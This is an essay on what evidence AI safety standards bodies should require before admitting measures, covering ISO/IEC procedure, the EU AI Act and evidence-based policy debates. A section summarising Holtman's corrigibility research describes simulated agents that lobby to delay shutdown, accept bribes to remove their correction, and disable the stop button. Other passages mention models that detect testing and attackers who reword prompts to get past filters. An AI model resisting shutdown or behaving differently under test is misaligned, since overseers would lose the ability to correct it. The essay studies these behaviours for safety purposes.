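# What evidence a technical measure should need before it enters an AI safety standard

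## How a technical measure enters an AI safety standard

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way to make, test or manage something, so that people who have never dealt with each other can follow the same rules. AI safety standards address the risks of AI systems, and may list risks for developers to assess, safeguards to install, tests to run or records to keep.

Standards bodies are organisations that write and approve standards by a formal procedure. An AI safety standard can include technical measures, which are specific methods meant to reduce a risk from an AI system or to test for it. Admission is the decision to put a measure into a standard, and the evidence bar is the amount and kind of evidence the body requires first. If a body admits a measure that turns out not to work, everyone who follows the standard wastes resources on it and may feel safer because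 of it. Fewer developers will use an effective measure if the body leaves it out. Few authors have written directly about where the bar should be, so this section starts with the procedure and looks for where evidence enters it, if at all.

### The bodies and their hold on developers

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1. Its subcommittee 42 (SC 42) writes international standards on AI. The members are national standards bodies, and each country has one vote. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC, the regional counterparts of ISO and IEC, run a joint committee, JTC 21, which writes the standards that support the EU's AI Act. ETSI, which grew out of European telecommunications, works on the security of AI systems. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, develops standards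 under its own procedure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, contributes measurement research, guidance and experts to other bodies' work.

In its advice to standards writers, ISO calls implementation of its standards voluntary and forbids writers even to include a requirement to comply with the law. But a voluntary standard can become binding in practice. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system can make conformity a term of the contract. An auditor can certify that a company meets a standard, and customers can then refuse suppliers who lack the certificate. Legislators can attach legal advantages to conformity, as the EU does. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade also gives International Standards a special status, which is one reason ISO and IEC have detailed rules for making them.

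Those rules are the ISO/IEC Directives. ISO/IEC (2026) published the 21st edition of Part 1, on procedure, in July 2026. ISO (2026) told its committees by letter that the edition would take effect on 5 October 2026 and replace the separate supplements that ISO, IEC and JTC 1 had used.

### What a committee can admit, and how strongly

An output filter is a program that checks a language model's draft answers before the user sees them and blocks any that would help with something dangerous, such as making a nerve agent. A committee could include the filter in a standard as a safeguard, with a clause that calls for developers to run one. It could instead include a test method, such as a fixed set of dangerous requests and a procedure for counting how many harmful answers get past whatever filter the developer has. Or, without necessarily mentioning filters, it could include a management process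 under which the developer picks safeguards for the risks it has identified, makes someone responsible for them and keeps records.

A committee separately chooses how binding to make the text about a filter. Anyone claiming conformity with the standard must meet its requirements, which are usually marked by "shall". A developer can decline a recommendation, marked by "should", and still claim conformity. Information, in a note or an informative annex, binds nobody and may only explain what filters are and how they work. A committee could therefore reasonably want much more evidence to require a filter than to describe one in a note.

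### An output filter goes to committee

Only national bodies, committees, certain liaison organisations and the ISO and IEC leadership can propose an international standard. An AI developer or university laboratory that wants a standard on safeguards for chat systems, for example with a clause that requires an output filter, has to work through one of them.

If the idea seems too undeveloped, the committee can register it as a preliminary work item. ISO and IEC allow this status for, among other things, emerging technologies "not yet sufficiently mature" for the later stages. The item lapses after 24 months if no formal proposal follows. A committee member can reasonably ask at this stage whether filters are ready, although the Directives contain no measure of readiness.

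Evidence can next be submitted with the formal proposal. The proposer must make a substantial case for market relevance, justify the need to standardise each aspect and present the intended impacts. An annex lists optional supporting material, including market figures, economic benefits, a short statement of any societal benefits, metrics for tracking the document's effect after publication and an estimate of how many copies the standard will sell. The list does not include a trial of the filter, though proposers are free to attach one.

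National bodies then have twelve weeks to vote, or eight if the committee's leadership shortens the ballot. Only votes from P-members, the national bodies that have agreed to take an active part in the committee, count. The proposal needs the support of two-thirds of those voting, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must also commit experts to the work. A national body must give a reason for a no vote, or the vote does not count, but it doesn't have to explain a yes vote. This is slightly odd if one thinks the proposer of a safety measure should carry the burden of proof.

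A working group of experts now drafts the text and works out what the filter clause will say. This is the easiest stage for an expert to ask how often the filter misses, on which models, and who measured it. The group may require an answer before keeping the clause, or keep it without one. A project has 36 months to reach the approval stage, with one possible extension of up to 12 months, and the central office cancels projects that overrun. Time spent on interlaboratory testing, in which several laboratories run the same method and compare their results, does not count toward the limit. A committee can therefore have tests run without risking cancellation for the delay, but it is not required to.

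When the experts agree on a draft, it goes to the whole committee for eight to sixteen weeks of comments, and the committee must respond to every comment. A delegation can use this stage to demand test results in writing. The chair then judges whether there is consensus, which need not be unanimous. The Directives define consensus as general agreement, without sustained opposition on a matter of substance from any "important part of the concerned interests", reached through a process that tries to take all views into account.

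The definition gives the chair considerable discretion. If a delegation objects at every meeting that nobody has tested the filter against determined attackers, the committee's leadership first decides whether the objection comes from an important part of the concerned interests. If not, the leadership notes the objection and carries on. If so, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it, but if that fails, the work can still go ahead with the objection on record. The delegation can appeal. The chair can also skip the committee stage where the experts already agree, although the Directives advise against this if it would compromise consensus or quality.

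All national bodies then vote on the enquiry draft over twelve weeks. They can open the draft to public comment, which is probably the best opportunity in the process for an outsider who has test results but no committee seat. The European procedure has a comparable stage. The German standards body DIN published the draft of EN 18286, a European standard for AI providers, on 20 February 2026 and took comments until 20 April (DIN, 2026).

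The enquiry draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are not counted. The second condition is often harder to meet. If only 24 P-members vote, 16 votes in favour satisfy the two-thirds rule, but the draft still fails because the 8 negative votes are a third of the total. It needs 18 votes in favour to pass. A group of sceptical countries can therefore block an untested filter with just over a quarter of the votes, as long as each country gives technical comments with its vote.

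If the enquiry produces technical changes, the revised text normally goes to a final six-week vote under the same thresholds. Nobody can amend the text at this stage. If a researcher publishes an easy way around the filter during those weeks, a national body can only vote no and explain why, or leave a comment for the next review. After publication, the committee must review a first edition within five years, which is a long time for a filter because the models behind it change quickly. Each time the committee confirms the document, it can put off the next review by up to twelve years, though it can also start a revision at any time.

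A committee can also use a shorter route, the adoption process, for a document that an outside organisation has already published, such as an industry consortium's filter specification. After a four-week ballot on whether to begin, the document goes straight to the enquiry vote. Most of the technical argument will already have happened under the consortium's rules, and national bodies get fewer chances to ask what evidence supports the specification.

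### What the written rules demand

Part 2 of the Directives sets the rules on wording. Its ninth edition dates from May 2021 (ISO/IEC, 2021), and the new Part 1 still refers to it. The most important rule for safety measures is verifiability. Drafters usually say that a standard may include a requirement only if someone can objectively verify it.

"The filter shall be sufficiently strong" fails that rule because two inspectors could disagree about what counts as sufficient. "The developer shall run an output filter on every answer" passes because an inspector can check whether the filter runs. "The filter shall block 99 per cent of the requests in the annexed test set" also passes, if the test set exists. But the rule requires only that compliance can be checked, not that it does any good. A filter that an unskilled user can easily get around satisfies the second requirement as well as an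 excellent one does. The third requirement is better, though its value depends on how closely the test set resembles what real attackers try.

The committee also chooses the type of document. Part 1 lays down different conditions for each.

| Document | When a committee may publish it | Vote needed | Requirements allowed? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | After consensus in the committee and the national ballots | Two-thirds of P-member votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes negative | Yes | First review within five years |
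| Technical Specification | The subject is still under development, or a draft standard has stalled or failed its ballot | Two-thirds of P-members voting | Yes | First review within five years |
| Publicly Available Specification | There is an urgent market need | Simple majority of P-members voting | Yes | Six years at most, then conversion or withdrawal |
| Technical Report | The committee wants to publish information or explain the reasons for requirements elsewhere | Simple majority of P-members voting | No | First review within five years |

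A new and disputed filter would fit most naturally into a Technical Specification. The Directives permit competing specifications with different technical solutions, as long as they do not conflict with an existing International Standard. A Technical Report could describe filters as part of the "state of the art", a phrase that different documents define differently. A Publicly Available Specification can contain a "shall", yet it requires only an urgent market need and a simple majority. All three types of document require less agreement than an International Standard, but no rule ties the type of document to the amount of testing behind the measure.

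The ISO and IEC procedure as a whole requires market relevance and a statement of intended impacts, but none of its stages, voting thresholds or conditions for document types obliges a committee to find that a measure reduces harm before admitting it. This is understandable, because the same procedure covers everything from machine tools to management systems, and an effectiveness test that suited all of them would be hard to write. Individual committees can set a stricter test. If they don't, the participants decide how much evidence the filter needs, and participation in committees is uneven.

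### Harmonised standards and the AI Act

Standards carry more weight under European law. The AI Act sets legal requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or control critical infrastructure. It leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the request of the European Commission. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, explains the process in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief it wrote soon after the Act entered into force in August 2024. A European standards body drafts the standard and the Commission assesses it. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities start by assuming the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider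 may still prove compliance another way, but doing so is harder. The Commission's assessment is also another opportunity to ask for evidence after the committee has finished.

Documents that contain only guidance and recommendations cannot confer the presumption, as the Joint Research Centre points out, so a European guide that merely recommended output filters would give a provider no legal protection. The brief also puts much of the burden of proof on the provider. In its account of risk management, standards need not prescribe particular safeguards for every system, but providers should test the ones they choose, with suitable metrics and thresholds, to show that they work. Each provider would then have to show that its own filter works in its own system, and JTC 21 would never have to decide whether filters work in general.

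The Commission's May 2023 request covers ten subjects: risk management, data governance and quality, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. It leaves out the Act's obligations for general-purpose AI models, the kind that run chatbots. A harmonised standard would therefore apply to our output filter mainly where a provider builds such a model into a high-risk system.

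The first result was EN 18286:2026, a quality management standard that took almost three and a half years to go from request to legal effect. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission had published its reference. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) identifies the legal act as Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 and describes EN 18286 as the first harmonised standard under the AI Act. The standard gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system.

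ISO and IEC had already published an international standard on a similar subject, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, in December 2023. But according to adamleonsmith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that this standard was not fully aligned with the final text of the Act. A comparison by BSI (2026), the British standards body, shows some of the gaps: ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation select among its controls, and it has nothing that matches the Act's duty to report serious incidents.

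The other requested standards were still to come when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286 on 30 July. It described the standard as one of the first in a wider set that would cover risk management, cybersecurity, logging and other areas. When Arthur Cox wrote in December, EN 18286 was the only standard the Commission had cited, so there was no presumption of conformity for the other nine subjects. The Joint Research Centre had reported in 2024 that drafting was running late because committees struggled to agree on new projects and their scope.

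EN 18286, the first standard approved under the AI Act, covers quality management, so its approval is little evidence about which safeguards work. It deals with governance, control over a system's life cycle, and documentation. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes its contents as practical processes that people can verify. An auditor can check whether a provider has a procedure for choosing and reviewing its safeguards without judging whether output filters work. The people drafting the robustness and cybersecurity standards will probably find it harder to avoid judging whether specific safeguards work.

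## The case for admitting only engineered and tested measures

The people drafting a robustness or cybersecurity standard could admit only engineered measures, meaning those that someone has built and tested on a real system. A theoretical proposal, supported only by an argument or a proof, would have to wait until someone builds and tests it.

The first argument for the rule is that engineers use a standard's requirements to find out what to build, and assessors use them to find out what to check. The Joint Research Centre wants the AI Act's standards to be clear to both, with explicit criteria for implementing each requirement and for assessing compliance. It also warns that many abstract or open requirements would be highly counterproductive.

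Suppose a committee writes that "the agent shall have a design that makes it accept shutdown", where an agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself. If nobody has such a design, the engineer has to guess what would satisfy the clause, and the assessor has to accept the guess or invent a test. The developer may well get a certificate anyway, which customers will probably take to mean that somebody has dealt with the risk. An untestable measure can be worse than none, because some customers will then give the agent more access than they otherwise would have. The ISO and IEC rule on verifiability prevents only some of this, since it doesn't cover whether a measure works.

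Some security specialists want the same kind of clause. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) set out an agenda for the field based on the views of more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. For example, to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, they want a standard to name controls such as encryption, access limits and network segmentation "with measurable properties", and they reject clauses that merely require adequate protection. They want a standard on monitoring to specify how quickly a monitor must detect an attack, how often it may raise a false alarm and how much of the system it must cover. They fear that companies will otherwise comply without becoming more secure.

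The experts ranked security standards seventh for cost-effectiveness but left them out of the ten most important priorities. Some authors work for companies that sell security testing or monitoring and could profit from such standards. They disclose this, and independent reviewers checked the recommendations for bias. The agenda bases its case for measurable clauses on experience and doesn't compare them with vaguer ones, so it is better evidence of what specialists want than of how much measurable clauses would improve safety.

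### No route to conformity

Koen Holtman, a Dutch AI safety researcher, has described, as a participant in JTC 21, what happens when a committee cannot find the evidence it wants. He is open to new research. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), he wrote a style guide to help experts contribute to JTC 21's planned catalogue of AI risks and ways to manage them. He also led the pilot of the AI Standards Lab, which reviews the AI safety literature and rewrites it in the language of standards.

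A common worry about AI safety standards is that nobody knows how to verify that a sufficiently powerful system is safe, and that experts disagree about what evidence would be enough. Holtman thinks this is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because a committee can always decide not to agree. Suppose its standard is meant to define what counts as safe enough, but the experts can't agree on an evidence-based way to verify that a given system reaches that level. The finished standard then contains no method the developer could use to show that the system conforms, though this is usually left unstated. If the law makes conformity a condition of sale, the developer may never sell the system in that market. For an online service in the EU, this would mean blocking access for all EU residents.

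A high evidence bar can therefore restrict industry's products as well as protect industry from new duties. A standard for systems that control a power grid might require that operators can stop the system at any time. Suppose the committee accepts a tested method of showing this for a simple controller but finds none for an agent that can write and run its own programs. Only the controller can then conform, however many theoretical arguments the agent's developer offers.

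Holtman thinks the worst technologies are the easiest to handle, because experts who know that a technology makes a system wildly unpredictable quickly agree that they cannot define a way to verify its safety. He admits that deciding when something is safe enough is complicated in almost every field.

The argument depends heavily on how the committee words the standard. The agent fails to conform if the committee keeps the clause about stopping the system but leaves out every unproven way of showing compliance. If the committee instead deletes the clause because nobody has a tested measure, the agent can conform by meeting the remaining clauses. Holtman limits his claim to standards that define a level of safety. EN 18286, the quality management standard, sets no such level and would probably not stop our grid agent.

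Developers can sometimes still sell a system when the standard gives them no way to comply. Holtman notes that the AI Act gives developers several other legal options, which he does not list, and says that none of them avoids all expert scrutiny. That scrutiny looks weaker than he suggests. Providers of biometric systems who do not apply harmonised standards must use an outside assessor. But for most other uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as hiring and credit scoring, providers assess their own systems, with or without a standard, and the authorities may inspect them later.

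Legislators can also postpone the duties. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that a package the Commission presented on 19 November 2025 included a proposal to apply the high-risk rules only once standards and other support tools were available. The resulting law entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU responded to the late standards by giving developers more time rather than keeping their products off the market.

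### Rough consensus and running code

Supporters of a strict rule can point to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the protocols for exchanging data over the internet. David Clark, one of the internet's early architects, summed up its way of working in 1992 as "rough consensus and running code". Rough consensus means that a group can go ahead once it has properly considered every objection, even if some members still disagree. Running code means that a working program carries more weight than an argument that the program would work.

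Since 2011, the IETF has had two formal levels of maturity for its standards. A specification can become a Proposed Standard, the lower level, when it is stable and has been thoroughly reviewed, and it usually doesn't need to have been implemented. To become an Internet Standard, it needs at least two independent implementations that interoperate, widespread deployment and successful use.

One way to test a standard is to have two teams write separate programs from its text. If the programs connect and exchange data correctly, the text was probably clear and complete enough to build from. An AI safety committee could similarly ask two laboratories to each build an output filter from the same draft clause, then compare how the filters behave. If the results differ widely, the clause is too vague for engineers and assessors to use.

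The test would provide much less evidence about safety. Operators find out almost at once when two mail servers fail to exchange a message, but a developer may never find out that a filter let through instructions for a nerve agent. Two filters from independent teams can also share a weakness, so that they agree with each other while both miss the same attack. Wi-Fi had a similar problem. The original 1997 standard included an encryption method, WEP, which worked between devices from different makers, but in 2001 researchers published an attack that let an eavesdropper recover the key.

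The IETF's rule supports part of the strict position, because it is a good reason to ask for independent implementations before trusting a text. But a safety measure also needs to be tested by people trying to defeat it. The IETF is also less strict than its slogan suggests, since it publishes Proposed Standards without requiring running code, and companies build products on them.

### A filter and a shutdown design

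Two examples illustrate how the strict rule would work. The first, with invented figures, is an output filter that a laboratory has tested on 2,000 dangerous requests, each of which led the model to draft a harmful answer. The filter misses 40 of the answers, or 2 per cent. If the requests are a random sample of the kind the committee cares about, the true miss rate is probably between about 1.5 and 2.7 per cent.

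The second measure, from Holtman's own paper *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), is a mathematical design for a corrigible agent, one that does not resist when authorised people try to change its goals or switch it off. His example is an agent that runs a car factory and picks the actions that earn it the most reward over time. In each step it can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 points each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 point each. People turn against petrol cars, and at the end of the sixth step they press a button that changes the reward for a petrol car to minus 2.

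The agent can also build nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for a later press. A normal step is worth 20 points before the press and 10 after it, while lobbying reduces a step's score by only 2, so delaying the press often gives a higher total. In the simulations, an agent with enough lobbying power delayed the press for all 25 steps of the factory's life.

Holtman removes the incentive to lobby by giving the agent a one-off reward when someone presses the button. Let N be the total reward the agent could still expect if the old rewards continued, and S the total it can expect under the new ones. The one-off reward is N − S, so after the press the agent expects S + (N − S) = N. It expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it gains nothing by lobbying. After the press, no action can change the one-off reward, and the agent does best by following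 the new rewards and building electric cars. Holtman compares the simulated agent with and without this correction at five levels of lobbying power, and the corrected agent stopped lobbying at all five.

He also proves that the design works in a large class of imaginary worlds if three conditions hold. The most important is that nothing in the agent's surroundings makes it lose or give up its reward function. The other two are that neither the rewards nor the physics of the world depend on which reward function the agent holds. A more complex version of the design does not need the condition on physics.

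Holtman describes what happens when the first condition fails. In one simulation, a visitor offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes the correction. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six. With a 10,000-point penalty for changing its reward function, it still accepts, but only for about 5,000 cars. The proof doesn't cover the button's hardware either. In the simulations, a 1 per cent gain in production was enough to make the agent press the button itself or disable it, so engineers would have to make tampering require substantial resources. The paper's second version, from 2020, adds that an agent can satisfy all six of the paper's conditions for corrigibility and still lobby for other reasons.

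The committee could already base a requirement on the filter: "The developer shall run an output filter on every answer, shall measure its miss rate by the method in Annex A before each release, and shall not release a system with a miss rate above 3 per cent." An engineer would know what to build, and an assessor could repeat the test. The committee would also want a limit on false alarms, because a filter could meet the miss-rate limit by blocking every answer.

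The committee would also have to consider persistent attackers. If every rewording of a request had an independent 2 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 50 would have about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The test requests may also be too easy, because Gekker and colleagues point out that publicly known attacks are only a fraction of those that take place. A filter can still be poor after it has been measured, but the committee can at least debate the measured result.

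A clause based on the shutdown design might read: "The agent's reward function shall include the correction N − S." An engineer could follow it for a small planning program with an explicit reward function. Most of today's advanced agents, however, run on language models. Developers use rewards to train them, but the finished agent generally doesn't calculate N and S when someone tries to shut it down, so the engineer has nowhere to put the correction. Under the strict rule, a standard could not require or recommend the design for such agents. The paper could still help a committee define corrigibility and describe the risk that an agent will interfere with its own shutdown.

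Part of the paper is ordinary engineering and could enter a standard much sooner. Holtman suggests that a control centre regularly send the agent a signed message permitting it to continue, and that the agent's software treat silence as a press of the stop button. A committee could require that "the agent shall stop within ten seconds of the last valid message". An assessor could test this by cutting the messages and timing how long the agent takes to stop. The test would check the switch, but it would not show that the agent has no incentive to attack the control centre or forge the messages.

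For the full design to pass, somebody would first have to build it into an agent of the kind the standard covers. That agent would need good estimates of N and S. If the correction were too small, the agent would lose from a button press and have a reason to prevent it, and if it were too large, the agent would have a reason to cause one. When Holtman reduced the correction to 90 per cent of the proper size, the simulated agent gained a weak incentive to lobby.

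The builders could then put agents with and without the correction in situations where they gain by delaying shutdown, and count how often each one interferes. Another team should repeat the work from the written description. Holtman would like someone to rebuild his simulator from scratch, to increase confidence in the result. Outsiders would also have to try to bribe, trick or corrupt the agent. If the design passed these tests, the committee would have an interference rate to put in a clause, much like the filter's miss rate.

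### When no measure passes

The obvious objection is that a severe risk may end up with no measure at all. In the example, the standard would cover harmful answers in detail but offer almost nothing against an agent that works to prevent its own shutdown, which could be the worse problem. Gekker and colleagues insist on measurable controls, but they also want security requirements in place before vulnerable systems are widely deployed. A committee that waits for finished tests may act too late to do that.

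If nobody has a tested way to stop an agent, the strict reply is that the agent isn't ready and the developer should not deploy it. On this view, a clause requiring an unproven measure would only make the agent look ready. I find this persuasive as advice to a developer, and Holtman explains how a standard could give it legal force.

 It needs someone with the power to refuse, however.

Established industries offer some precedent. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, compares them with the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which explain how the companies will handle severe risks from their most capable models. Collman, Rogero and Brewer write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, but they speak only for themselves. They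 reviewed versions of the frameworks dated December 2023 to March 2025.

Nobody can legally run a nuclear plant without a deep understanding of how it works and enough redundant safeguards to survive several unexpected failures. Petroleum companies investigate accidents and near misses partly to find risks they had not documented, and managers must then explicitly accept each risk or plan how to reduce it. NASA frequently publishes numerical estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would halt.

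Collman and colleagues find nothing comparable in the five frameworks. None states how much risk may remain after safeguards or sets up a process for estimating that risk. Several treat a model's test results as the limit of its abilities, although a test can only show that a model is at least that capable. Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the total risk, including risks nobody has identified yet, and to stop when it exceeds the expected benefits.

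The nuclear comparison supports requiring developers to earn permission to proceed, but it gives less support for relying on numerical risk estimates. Nuclear engineers have decades of operating experience, and even an experienced organisation can be badly wrong. Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Two of the 135 shuttle missions ended in disaster. Collman and colleagues accept that some estimates will be guesses, but want companies to publish them so that others can challenge them.

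Anthropic's framework left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand that ability well enough. Collman and colleagues answer that poor understanding is no reason to leave a risk out. A committee that applied the strict rule carelessly would make the same mistake if it dropped the shutdown risk from a standard along with the untested shutdown design. "Do not deploy" is meaningful only if the standard still names the risk and sets a condition that a developer can fail.

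Even then, a developer may decline to follow a voluntary standard. In the framework that MIRI reviewed, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A standard that no product can meet will keep a dangerous product off the market only if a regulator or enough customers insist on conformity.

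## The case for admitting promising measures before they are proven

If a committee keeps every untested safeguard out of its standard and developers sell their systems anyway, the public has less protection. Some people therefore want committees to admit promising measures before the evidence is complete, provided they have a plausible way of working and some early results.

The case for admitting unproven measures is strongest where the harm would be severe and irreversible. Suppose an agent runs a power grid, and researchers have a monitor that seems to catch agents interfering with their own shutdown but has been tested only on smaller agents. If the committee recommends the monitor and it proves useless, operators will have wasted money, but the committee can remove the recommendation from the standard. Leaving out a monitor that would have worked could allow the agent to wreck transformers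 that take years to replace, and the committee couldn't undo that damage by revising the standard.

A demand for full proof also means that the person who proposes the monitor has to show that it works, while nobody has to show that the grid is safe without it. The more evidence the committee requires, the more often it will do nothing, however serious the risk is.

Some evidence about a measure comes only from using it. Suppose the monitor raises no false alarms in 2,000 test sessions. The true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 670, or about 1,500 false alarms a day on a service with a million daily sessions. Laboratories can't easily test on that scale, or recruit every kind of attacker who will turn up once the monitor protects something valuable. If a standard recommends the monitor and a uniform way for all operators to log its alarms, the committee will have much better evidence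 for the next edition.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

The fullest published version of this argument is about laws. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. A few days earlier, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) had argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal" policy needs strong evidence of the risks it addresses. They thought major legislation could do more harm than good if legislators did not understand those risks. They also criticized US and EU rules for using training computation thresholds without solid evidence for the numbers.

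Bommasani and colleagues wanted research on marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds to what existing tools such as search engines already create. They also wanted more disclosure from developers and an early warning system that combines laboratory tests with reports of real incidents. They proposed a blueprint that would set out in advance which policy responses suit which possible events, such as a model gaining a dangerous ability.

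In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied that too high a standard of evidence makes it harder to get evidence. They start from the claim that existing evidence gives a biased picture of the risks.

Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. It is easy to test whether a model makes openly hostile remarks about a group, and developers can train it not to, but subtler biases remain in how the model describes people. Much of the research comes from companies that regulation would affect, or from academics they have funded or employed. There is also no record of an unprecedented accident before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful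 missions before it broke apart on its tenth.

The Challenger example supports the argument less well than the other examples do, because there was evidence of danger and the people in charge gave it too little weight. Engineers at the company that made the boosters had data on damaged seals and argued against launching in the cold, but managers overruled them.

Casper and colleagues note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent years calling for more research to delay regulation, and argue that calls for evidence about AI could serve the same purpose. They also point out that five of the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 statement had commercial ties that it did not disclose. These ties are a good reason to read the statement carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

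A standards committee would benefit most from distinguishing two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, and process rules limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues concede that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they argue that a legislator who knows too little about a risk has more reason to adopt process rules that require records and reports about it.

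Casper and colleagues list 15 aims for such rules. Developers would, for example, register their frontier models, let outsiders assess the risks, document any procedures for shutting a model down and report serious incidents. Without these duties, companies have a reason to avoid writing dangers down, since opposing lawyers could use the documents in court. Casper and colleagues don't estimate the cost, but they expect the burden to be light, partly because leading developers have already promised to do some of this work.

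Applied to standards, the argument strongly supports a clause such as "the developer shall document how operators can stop the agent, and shall report every failed attempt". The committee can admit this clause without proof that any shutdown design works, and the reports would help it compare designs later. The argument gives much less support to a clause requiring a particular untested design, such as Holtman's correction to an agent's rewards. That clause would change the agent itself, so Casper and colleagues' own concession could justify waiting.

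Bommasani and Casper argue mainly about how well legislators must understand a risk before they act. A standards committee also needs evidence about whether a measure works. Its members could all agree that agents might resist shutdown and still not know whether a proposed monitor would detect it.

### Rules that produce evidence

The two sides moved closer in 2025, when Bommasani and 19 co-authors published a second statement in *Science*. In an interview about it, Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani said that policy should speed up the production of evidence so that a shortage does not paralyse governments. He wanted companies to let outsiders test models before release and to publish the results, and he wanted legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. He also acknowledged that people had used demands for evidence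 to obstruct regulation, one of Casper's main complaints.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also recommended several forms of "evidence-generating policy". It took a broad view of evidence because the science of testing AI is still immature. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, said governments could help research by setting up evidence-generating reporting from frontier developers.

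*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review of AI risks whose writing group included Bommasani and Casper, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it leaves the dilemma unresolved.

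Models reportedly now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes testing before release less reliable. A committee that insists on laboratory results may therefore wait a long time for evidence that is weaker than it hoped. But the same problem would also hide faults in a measure that the committee admitted early.

The review also reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies acted without proof of the danger, and supporters of early admission want committees to be willing to do roughly the same.

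### Can a standard help an idea mature?

Before the AI Act became law, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that safety researchers should take standards more seriously. They wrote that a safety practice in the United States often begins in an informal network of industry experts. A private standards body may then turn it into a standard, legislators may cite the standard in a law, and international bodies may spread it to other countries. They expected some "theoretical, vague, or nascent ideas" to mature into accepted practices and become candidates for standards. They worried that good practices would arrive too late for regulation unless researchers joined standards committees early.

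The proposal is more cautious than it sounds. O'Keefe and colleagues value standards partly because experts can use them to recommend well-tested ideas, so measures would do most of their maturing before admission. They want the expertise and the institutions in place early. They would also like standards bodies to state how much a standard reduces the worst risks when developers apply it properly, which would be very hard for an untested measure.

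A commenter on the post went further and hoped that standards would direct research, for example toward mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. This could well happen, because once a standard recommends a type of safeguard, developers have a commercial reason to pay people to improve it. They may also stop paying for research on safeguards that the standard leaves out.

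Peter Cihon, who had written an earlier report on AI standards, was more doubtful. He replied to O'Keefe and colleagues that standards have difficulty influencing the leading developers and are most useful for spreading the practices those developers have created to everyone else, which raises the minimum level of safety.

If Cihon is right, an early clause on shutdown would have little effect on the laboratories that build the most capable agents, where a new danger would probably appear first. It could help later, when other companies build similar agents, but by then the committee would probably have more evidence. Cihon thought the difficulty could be overcome, and he suggested that a new standards body for AI safety might make sense. He also proposed regularly surveying experts on how mature each candidate practice is. A committee with few test results could use such a survey, although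 experts can agree that a practice is mature even when no one has measured its effect.

### Experimental measures in a catalogue

The AI Standards Lab, whose pilot Holtman led, has tried to make new measures available to committees without vouching for them. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), which Holtman co-authored, catalogues things that can cause harm in general-purpose AI and measures that can reduce the risk, from the collection of training data to monitoring after release. The Lab put the entries in the public domain so that committees can paste them straight into a draft.

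Gipiškis and colleagues chose the measures by surveying the literature, and mostly left out those that four ISO/IEC standards already covered. They gave each measure a title and a description in the style of a dictionary or introductory textbook, and deliberately omitted whether or when anyone should use it. An early entry, for example, describes how developers can document how they collected and annotated their data.

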